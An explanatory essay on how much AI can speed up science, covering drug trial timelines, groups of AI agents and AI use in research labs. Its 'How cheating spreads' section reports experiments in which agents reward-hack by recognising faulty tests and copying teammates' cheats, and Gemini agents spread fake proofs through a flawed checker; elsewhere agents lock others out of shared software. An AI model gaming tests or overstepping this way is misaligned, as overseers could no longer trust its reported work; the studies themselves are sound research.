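In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He counts the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. He expects this AI to plan and direct experiments as well as analyze data.

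The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from this essay. Amodei lists five things that limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them much better than people do now.
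- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials, which well-behaved AI would respect.
- Physical laws allow no exceptions.

He thinks these limits would hold AI back a great deal at first and less over time, as it found ways around them. For example, it might learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals.

Amodei bases his figure of tenfold acceleration on the claim that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He doesn't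 expect a hundredfold acceleration, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on others.

This evidence is mixed. The same people may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money and talented colleagues. Amodei also mentions that some discoveries, including mRNA vaccines, came years late because other scientists didn't support promising work. Conformity caused these delays, since the people who had the ideas were already intelligent enough.

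His answer to the objection about trials is more original. He agrees that they involve needless bureaucracy, but thinks much of their slowness comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Statisticians can make this exact. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about

*n* = 16 (σ/δ)²

patients per group, where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients.

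Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 as an effective product that moved quickly. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he says they "arguably" should have done so in about two. His forecast would be possible if each drug took about a year, companies tested many at once, and a few rounds of trial and error were enough. He adds that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used once they exist.

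A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will remain only a bit smarter than the best humans for those 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, Amodei grants that AI will probably build more powerful AI, but he predicts a smaller effect than people imagine because the returns to intelligence decrease. For medicines, the dispute is largely about whether a much smarter AI could make trials shorter or unnecessary.

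### The Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows which steps in developing a medicine can take less time. The table covers the period from when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome to when the FDA authorized the vaccine.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| First batch and permission for human tests | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
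| Early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Phase 3 trial, up to the application | July 27 to November 30 | 126 |
| FDA review | November 30 to December 18 | 18 |

Designing the vaccine took only two days because researchers had spent years on related coronaviruses and already knew how to stabilize the protein the vaccine is based on. Instant design would have shortened the whole process from 342 days to 340, or by 0.6 percent.

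Mass production has no row because it ran alongside the trials. Companies normally wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, but in August 2020 the US government agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Moderna also started Phase 3 before Phase 2 had finished. The FDA's review took 18 days, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months. Money and urgency removed most of the waiting between steps and most of the review time.

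They did less to shorten Phase 3. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of them. Enough volunteers also had to catch the disease to show whether the vaccine worked. Among 30,000 volunteers, 185 people in the placebo group fell ill and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 94 percent of cases (1 − 11/185). A trial needs few cases to detect an effect this large, and the virus was spreading fast enough for them to occur within months.

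Amodei's nine months matches the time from the first volunteer's injection to emergency authorization. Moderna's vaccine did not receive full approval until January 2022. Two months would have been too short for any Phase 3 trial of this kind, so regulators would have had to rely on antibody measurements or on deliberately infecting volunteers. Authorizing the vaccine that early would have saved many lives because it worked, but regulators would have had to decide before a Phase 3 trial had shown that it did.

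### Rentosertib

Developing a drug for a slow disease follows a very different timeline. Insilico's rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and has a median survival of about two to four years after diagnosis. Using data from patients' tissue and the scientific literature, the company's software ranked a protein called TNIK first among possible targets. Nobody had studied TNIK as a target for this disease. A second program designed molecules to block it. The first ones bound well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down quickly, so chemists had to improve them over further rounds.

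Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) puts the time to a candidate at under 18 months and the cost at about $2.6 million. The company compares this with $430 million for a typical preclinical program, but that standard estimate includes the cost of failed projects. The steps after that took much longer:

| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | September 2019 to February 2021 | 17 |
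| Laboratory and animal tests | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| Tests in healthy volunteers, preparation for Phase 2 | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 |
| Phase 2a trial | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3 trial, up to first results | September 2026 to December 2029 | 39 |
| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

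The starting month is approximate, and everything after September 2026 is the company's plan, as reported by Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient on September 9, and it plans for approval about four years later. The total of 11 years is at the short end of Aitken's range. It would be longer if Insilico hadn't skipped Phase 2b (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*), a further trial that companies often use to settle the dose. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a company reach a drug candidate quickly, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

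The Phase 2a results, summarized in *AI Meets IPF*, were encouraging but uncertain. Doctors measured how much air 71 patients could forcefully breathe out at the start and after 12 weeks. The 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 mL, while the 17 on placebo lost 20 mL. The difference is 119 mL, but the published ranges for the two groups imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −11 to 248 mL, so the drug might do nothing. This was also the best result among three dosing schedules, so luck likely contributed to it.

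### Biology, rules and poor predictions

Phase 3 is the longest part of the timeline, at 39 months. Insilico plans to spend 26 months enrolling 320 patients, 12 months treating the last of them and one month analyzing the data. Biology accounts for most of the year of treatment, because the disease progresses slowly and a benefit at 12 weeks may not last. Enrollment is slow partly because the disease is rare. With about 50 hospitals taking part, each needs to enroll only one patient every four months.

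But the trial needs 320 patients largely because nobody knows how well the drug works. The Phase 2a figures imply a σ of about 195 mL. If Insilico knew that the true difference was 119 mL, it would need about 86 patients in total. If the difference were half as large, it would need about 345. Both numbers are probably too low, since patients are likely to vary more over a year than over 12 weeks, but the ratio between them would stay the same. At the planned pace, enrolling 86 patients would take seven months instead of 26.

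Rules are most visible in the nine months of application and review, but they also require the trials themselves. Regulators require trials because animal tests and small trials predict a drug's effects so poorly. If researchers could predict those effects in people as reliably as engineers predict the load a bridge can carry, regulators could safely require less testing. Some of what looks like institutional delay is therefore caused by a lack of knowledge. Even with that knowledge, regulators might not require less, because rules can outlast the reasons for them.

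The 25-month gap before Phase 3 is harder to classify. It wasn't biologically necessary, and rules probably explain only part of it. During that time, the company published its results, planned a larger trial and prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, while a similar Phase 2a trial continued in the United States. AI could do some of the planning, but it can't make investors commit money before they feel ready.

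So far, AI seems to have improved some predictions and not others. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' programs that used AI with similar programs that didn't. The AI programs succeeded 75 percent of the time in Phase 1, a substantial advantage, but did no better than the others in Phase 2. Roland finds this encouraging, because AI could have been pushing weak candidates through Phase 1 only for them to fail later. The results also suggest that AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at identifying which targets matter. But the sample is small, and most of the programs used AI to design molecules for known targets, so they hardly tested its ability to choose targets.

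### How much faster could it go?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that trials would still take years even if AI could design a perfect drug in seconds. For rentosertib, instant discovery would reduce the total from 132 months to 115, which is about 1.15 times faster. The bottleneck formula gives larger gains if AI can also speed up other steps. Each row below adds an assumption to the one above it:

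| Assumption | Total months | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery goes ten times faster | 117 | 1.1 |
| So do the gap before Phase 3 and the application and review | 86 | 1.5 |
| Better predictions reduce Phase 3 to 86 patients | 67 | 2.0 |
| Better predictions make Phase 2a unnecessary | 53 | 2.5 |

In the second row, *p* is 51/132, or about 0.39. The last two rows change the slow part of the process instead. Even the most optimistic total is more than four years, compared with Amodei's one year. To get much closer to one year, researchers would need a measurement that showed within weeks how a patient would be doing in a year. Amodei sees the same need in anti-aging drugs, where he guesses that reliable signs of how fast a person is aging may matter most.

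However, the formula describes how long one drug takes, while Amodei's forecast is about how much medicine improves. Companies can test thousands of drugs at once. If better predictions raised the share of candidates that win approval from 10 to 30 percent, the same number of candidates would yield three times as many drugs, even if none arrived any sooner. Parallel testing is limited because trials compete for patients. Ten companies with promising drugs for lung scarring would all need volunteers from the same small group.

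His forecast therefore seems most plausible for treatments with large, quick effects, and least plausible for slow diseases in which each round of learning takes years. A decade is long enough for several one-year rounds but only two 53-month rounds.

### Faster trials and the case for slow ones

Some reforms combine trials, as in a platform trial, where several drugs share the same hospitals and placebo group. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses a platform for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, to estimate that a combined Phase 2 and 3 takes 37 months, while separate phases typically take about 80. This would save more time than AI saved in discovering rentosertib, and it mainly requires companies and hospitals to cooperate.

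Other reforms speed up regulators. In 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promise some companies a review in one or two months. Such a voucher would save rentosertib at most five months out of 132, because the review takes only six. The agency has also issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. A 2022 US law may matter more in the long run because it allows companies to replace animal tests with cell-based tests or computer models, which gives them a reason to develop better predictions.

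Companies can also run trials in countries with lighter rules. Insilico first gave rentosertib to people in Australia, where early trials can often start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Amodei suggests that AI might help create places with less bureaucracy.

The case for slow trials begins with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women around 1960. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data. A small trial can easily miss such harms. If none of *n* patients taking a drug has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In a trial of 86 patients where half receive the drug, a serious side effect that affects 7 percent of users could go unseen. In a trial of 320, again with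 half receiving the drug, the limit is about 2 percent.

Slow trials also lead to deaths when a drug works. If rentosertib works and is approved on schedule, half or more of the people diagnosed in September 2026 will probably have died by then. Many of them would accept the risk of an unproven drug. But doctors used to treat the same disease with a combination of prednisone, azathioprine and N-acetylcysteine, which seemed reasonable because it reduces inflammation. When the PANTHER trial compared it with a placebo, 8 of 77 patients on the combination died, against 1 of 78 on the placebo.

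## Groups of AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. They could all make the same mistake at once, as doctors did with the drug combination tested in the PANTHER trial. This is especially likely if they all run on the same model. AI agents could also form a population much larger and better connected than any human one.

### A collective brain made of copies

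In *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a March 2025 interview with Henrich, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AIs should be far better at culture than people are. Each person has to learn from scratch what others already know, while a company can copy a trained AI along with everything it has learned. AIs might also number in the billions, exchange internal states instead of words, and communicate with everyone at once. Patel was talking about future systems that could do any job a person can do at a computer, and he suggested that to them we would be like the isolated Tasmanians.

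Henrich saw "great potential" in this but worried about losing useful accidents. Many innovations began when someone copied something incorrectly, and others came from chance meetings. Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more often if their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force human societies to try new things, and a uniform population of AIs might face no equivalent pressure.

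In Henrich's model of toolmaking, skill rises only because learners' results vary, so perfect copying (α and β both zero) would prevent all losses but also all gains. AI agents that copied each other perfectly would have to get new ideas from their own problem-solving.

Patel replied that AIs could make variation easy. Suppose AI workers staffed a company as effective as the early SpaceX. Its owner could make a thousand copies, give each a different hardware problem, run other teams with different habits alongside them and keep whatever worked best. Human companies can't do this, because nobody knows exactly what made them good. Henrich warned that a culture copied too faithfully may no longer work a decade later, and he also suggested keeping many variants.

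That leaves little disagreement between them in principle. In practice, someone has to support variants that look worse at first, and someone has to be able to tell which ones are better. This is easy to tell with a rocket, which either flies or doesn't. It is harder with institutions such as Europe's small nuclear families, whose effects took centuries to appear. Henrich credits cultural evolution with these too, and he is "not sure an AI would have thought of that."

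### Yes-men on servers

Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are training AI to be the same kind of student. They measure it on hard questions with known answers, and they want a compliant assistant.

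Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two great discoveries a year account for most scientific progress. But Amodei takes the late arrival of CRISPR gene editing as a case for more intelligence, while Wolf attributes it to a failure to ask whether a familiar thing might have a completely different use. Wolf also points out that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but this is weak evidence that good students make bad revolutionaries, because Einstein was two years younger than usual and did well in mathematics and physics.

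An OpenAI model used a theory from another field to disprove the unit distance conjecture, which most specialists believed was true. Language models have therefore produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, which Wolf wrote they had not yet done.

Wolf had anticipated part of this. He expected AI to find unusually elegant proofs soon, but said they wouldn't count as paradigm shifts because people had posed the questions. He also told Fortune (2025) that playing Go brilliantly is a smaller achievement than inventing it. By this standard, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also describes the work of a straight-A student, because Claude was given the targets. It designed proteins that bind to 14 of the 15, and outside companies confirmed this in the laboratory.

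None of these results opened a new field, so Wolf's forecast still stands for the discoveries he cares about most. But his explanation looks weaker, because a model trained to be helpful contradicted expert opinion when given an open question.

### Similar models, similar ideas

A group of original thinkers may still lack variety if they all come up with the same idea. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those who worked without AI all had unique ideas, while 94 percent of the ideas developed with ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle." In another study, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied. This is probably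 because so many people used the same model.

Agents running on the same model have the same problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working version of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose one of the same two programming projects, then ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. In a third experiment, agents sharing a computer system all tried to get their jobs accepted by sending constant requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

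Uniformity can cancel most of the advantage of numbers. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of thinking of the right approach to a problem. If 950 agents think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^950 ≈ 99.99%

If they fall into ten groups whose members all think alike, it is only

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The second population is effectively ten agents, no matter how much its owner pays to run it. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, where they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

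Agents can also divide up work when they are free to choose it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, with about a quarter as much computation. In the code that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient, so it isn't clear that talking helped. But only 12 flaws were found by both groups, which suggests that organizing the same model differently can lead to different discoveries.

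### Who talks to whom

Patel sees AIs' ability to communicate with everyone at once as an advantage. Research on human groups suggests that whether this helps depends on the problem. According to Youngblood and colleagues, fully connected groups quickly agree on a solution, which helps with easy tasks. Partly connected groups keep exploring more approaches and have produced complex inventions that fully connected groups never reached.

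Some evidence also supports Henrich's view of mistakes. In one game, each player had to pick a different color from their neighbors. Bots that held central positions in the network and occasionally acted at random helped people out of dead ends, but bots that acted at random more often did not. So engineers can put useful errors back in, if they get the amount right.

Groups of AIs may also be bad at preserving what they inherit. In one experiment, participants chose a neighbor's story and rewrote it, generation after generation. AI-only networks started with the most varied stories, but mixed networks of people and AIs became more varied over time. The AIs kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots. Combining different AI models gave part of the gain in variety that came from mixing people and AIs. In another experiment, researchers put three AI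 players into the first generation of a human group. The AIs introduced a strange but effective strategy that only one person in 600 found on their own, and four later generations of people kept using it.

### When one agent knows better

A group can also fail because its members go along with a wrong majority. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option. Each agent also had facts nobody else knew, and these were enough to show the other option was better. To choose correctly, the agents had to share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

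A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on most Claude models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for groups running on Claude Mythos 5. Human groups fail in the same way, often because people don't mention what only they know or don't press the point.

This is one of the few direct tests of whether more intelligence reduces conformity, and the reduction was apparently large. But the Mythos 5 groups still did worse than a single agent with all the facts. Anthropic also doubts that greater ability will fix coordination in general. In a conflict over shared software, its strongest models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

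### How cheating spreads

The largest experiments so far concern reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a test that contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to use special tricks to pass and to report a task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned its wrong answer.

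In some experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. The record labeled each piece "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table shows how often agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
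| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 94 percent comes from teams whose members all worked on the same problem, so agents who saw a cheat may also have had problems that were easier to cheat on. But when Vaid planted the cheats, seeing one accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for the same model and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setup.

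Vaid compares the results to people's tendency to break rules that they see others break. This is probably only part of the explanation, because agents also cheated when they had no group to conform to. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Signs that cheating would be accepted seem to have mattered more than a teammate's example. The record also showed agents how to cheat, which may be why many copied even rejected cheats.

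An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. When it came after, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

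According to the technology site tbreak, 100 Gemini agents in a Google DeepMind experiment were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in a simplified proof checker. Fake proofs spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. But without human prompting, some agents examined the fakes, warned others, refused to continue and filed complaints. Copies of one model can therefore disagree, even about whether to cheat.

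### The 950-agent search

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a large group of AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists." About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of these, which Anthropic named ART, was in viruses that infect bacteria and had a CRISPR-like pattern of repeats near the enzyme's gene.

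How much people contributed depends on which stages one counts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's statements on this. According to the announcement, the scientists only provided the first prompt and did the laboratory work. The technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but its human authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely."

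The discovery's originality is also disputed. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and claims only the surrounding system as new. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied these enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that the team had not published this but had shared unpublished work with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biology team has no access to them, but no public evidence settles the matter.

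If nothing leaked, the agents independently found in a day something that specialists considered worth years of study. That would be impressive, but comparing their speeds isn't fair, because Mestre's team was doing more than looking for the pattern. Nobody yet knows what ART does, or whether its enzyme is active. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) quotes a widely shared argument that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. This is close to Wolf's complaint. With CRISPR, too, finding the odd repeats was only the first step, and the agents have so far completed only that step with ART.

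Mestre has stopped using Claude. If other scientists also fear that their unpublished ideas will end up in a company's announcement, they will share less, and AI could shrink the human part of the collective brain.

### Societies of agents

Some researchers expect the next large advance in intelligence to come from groups like these. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the idea of a single, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong." They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that AI will follow the same path. (James Evans also took part in the studies of crowded scientific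 fields and of AI in science.)

Their best evidence comes from single models. In a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, models such as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned by simulating a debate between different points of view, although nobody had trained them to. Strengthening the debate made the models more accurate. However, all the points of view in one model have access to the same facts. Separate agents have to share their information with each other, and most of Anthropic's groups failed to do this.

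In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly criticism of the group's essay in *Science*, the network scientist Petter Holme objects that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that the two may now roughly balance. If so, AI trained on human knowledge might get no further than people have. He cites the falling returns to scientific research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale. He also distrusts analogies between agents and human society, as well as promises from people with a stake in the technology. All three people who wrote the essay work with Google.

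Holme is right that the benefits of groups aren't automatic. His idea that AI may be facing a "wall of stupidity" is harder to defend after this year's mathematical proofs, and falling returns may only mean that research problems have become harder. Holme offers the idea as one possible explanation and suggests finding out which explanation is true before going ahead.

Evans and colleagues also do not expect good results just from having many agents. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Their model is the courtroom, which works because judge, lawyer and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Vaid proposes more specific rules, under which work is accepted only after it passes hidden tests and honest agents can reverse an acceptance. Such rules would make a society of agents more reliable, but the agents would have to wait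 for approval too.

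## AI research inside the leading laboratories

The companies that develop AI should be less reluctant to use it than almost anyone. Their researchers believe in the technology, get new models before the public does, and can change their own code without a regulator's approval. If AI doesn't speed up research there, reluctance is unlikely to be the main reason. An intelligence explosion would also have to start in a lab like these.

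In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month. Research has not sped up nearly as much.

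### What agents finish without help

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes reports that the success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

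The tasks came from researchers' daily work instead of a standard test. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. The success rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, but the sample still contains only work researchers chose to delegate.

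Some of the rise could therefore come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If easy tasks made up 26 percent of those delegated in March and 72 percent in October, the success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. But if researchers delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI warns that delegation may have changed.

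A success rate also isn't a measure of time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task anyway. With a success rate *s*, the expected time in hours is

0.75 + 3(1 − *s*)

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves no time at a 25 percent success rate, and at 23 percent it takes slightly longer than doing the task oneself. At 46 percent, delegating takes 2.4 hours, which is about 1.3 times faster, and at 79 percent it is 2.2 times faster. Researchers can also run several agents at once, but they still have to check all the results.

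Agents seem to have contributed less to the ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor judgment. When ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra were sampled, the researchers credited them to people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

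In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks these data undermine forecasts based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. By his calculation, such forecasts implied that the best AI in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. From OpenAI's actual work, he estimates about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The warning is useful because benchmarks favor well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. But some research tasks are vague or impossible, and people might not complete 80 percent of them either.

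### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. Yet AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

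In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. Here the term means that AI helps people design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than an AI improving itself on its own.

Both accounts could be true. If AI research is getting harder, as chip research did, AI could supply the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. It would then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it.

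Timing may matter too, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, most of them after the report. But frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. The report attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organization. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial interest in describing Google's AI as useful.

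Even if AI writes most of the code, research may not speed up much. If coding took a quarter of researchers' time and AI made it ten times faster, research would be only about 1.3 times faster overall by the bottleneck formula. Thomas Kwa of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck and took half the time at first, even instant coding can at most double useful output. Teams may write far more than twice as much code by testing ideas they would once have skipped, without finding good ideas more often.

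### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

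*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is based on METR's main measure, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI assistance alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

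The attribution to AI assistance is the weakest part. There was no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, before agents did much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new approach to training these models may have had as large an effect as the one METR now attributes to AI assistance.

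AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers instead of replacing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of work that AI leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to The Rundown AI. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

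Neither Google's report nor METR's can show whether culture explains the difference between the two companies. Google is also larger and has more products to maintain, and the companies measured different models in different ways.

### Better ideas still need experiments

If researchers are willing to use AI, the remaining limit might be a shortage of good ideas or of computing power to test them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders usually estimated. This seems to suggest that ideas are the limit, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

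An AI company uses computing power to test ideas as well as to train its final model, so a method that makes training cheap may have taken a long series of expensive experiments to find.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is research labor by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labor alone raises the rate only 1.46-fold, and doubling the rate without more computing power takes 3.5 times as much labor.

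Unlike the bottleneck formula, this one has no ceiling, because it assumes researchers can always make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder. If some experiments are indispensable, the formula will overestimate what a very large amount of AI labor can do.

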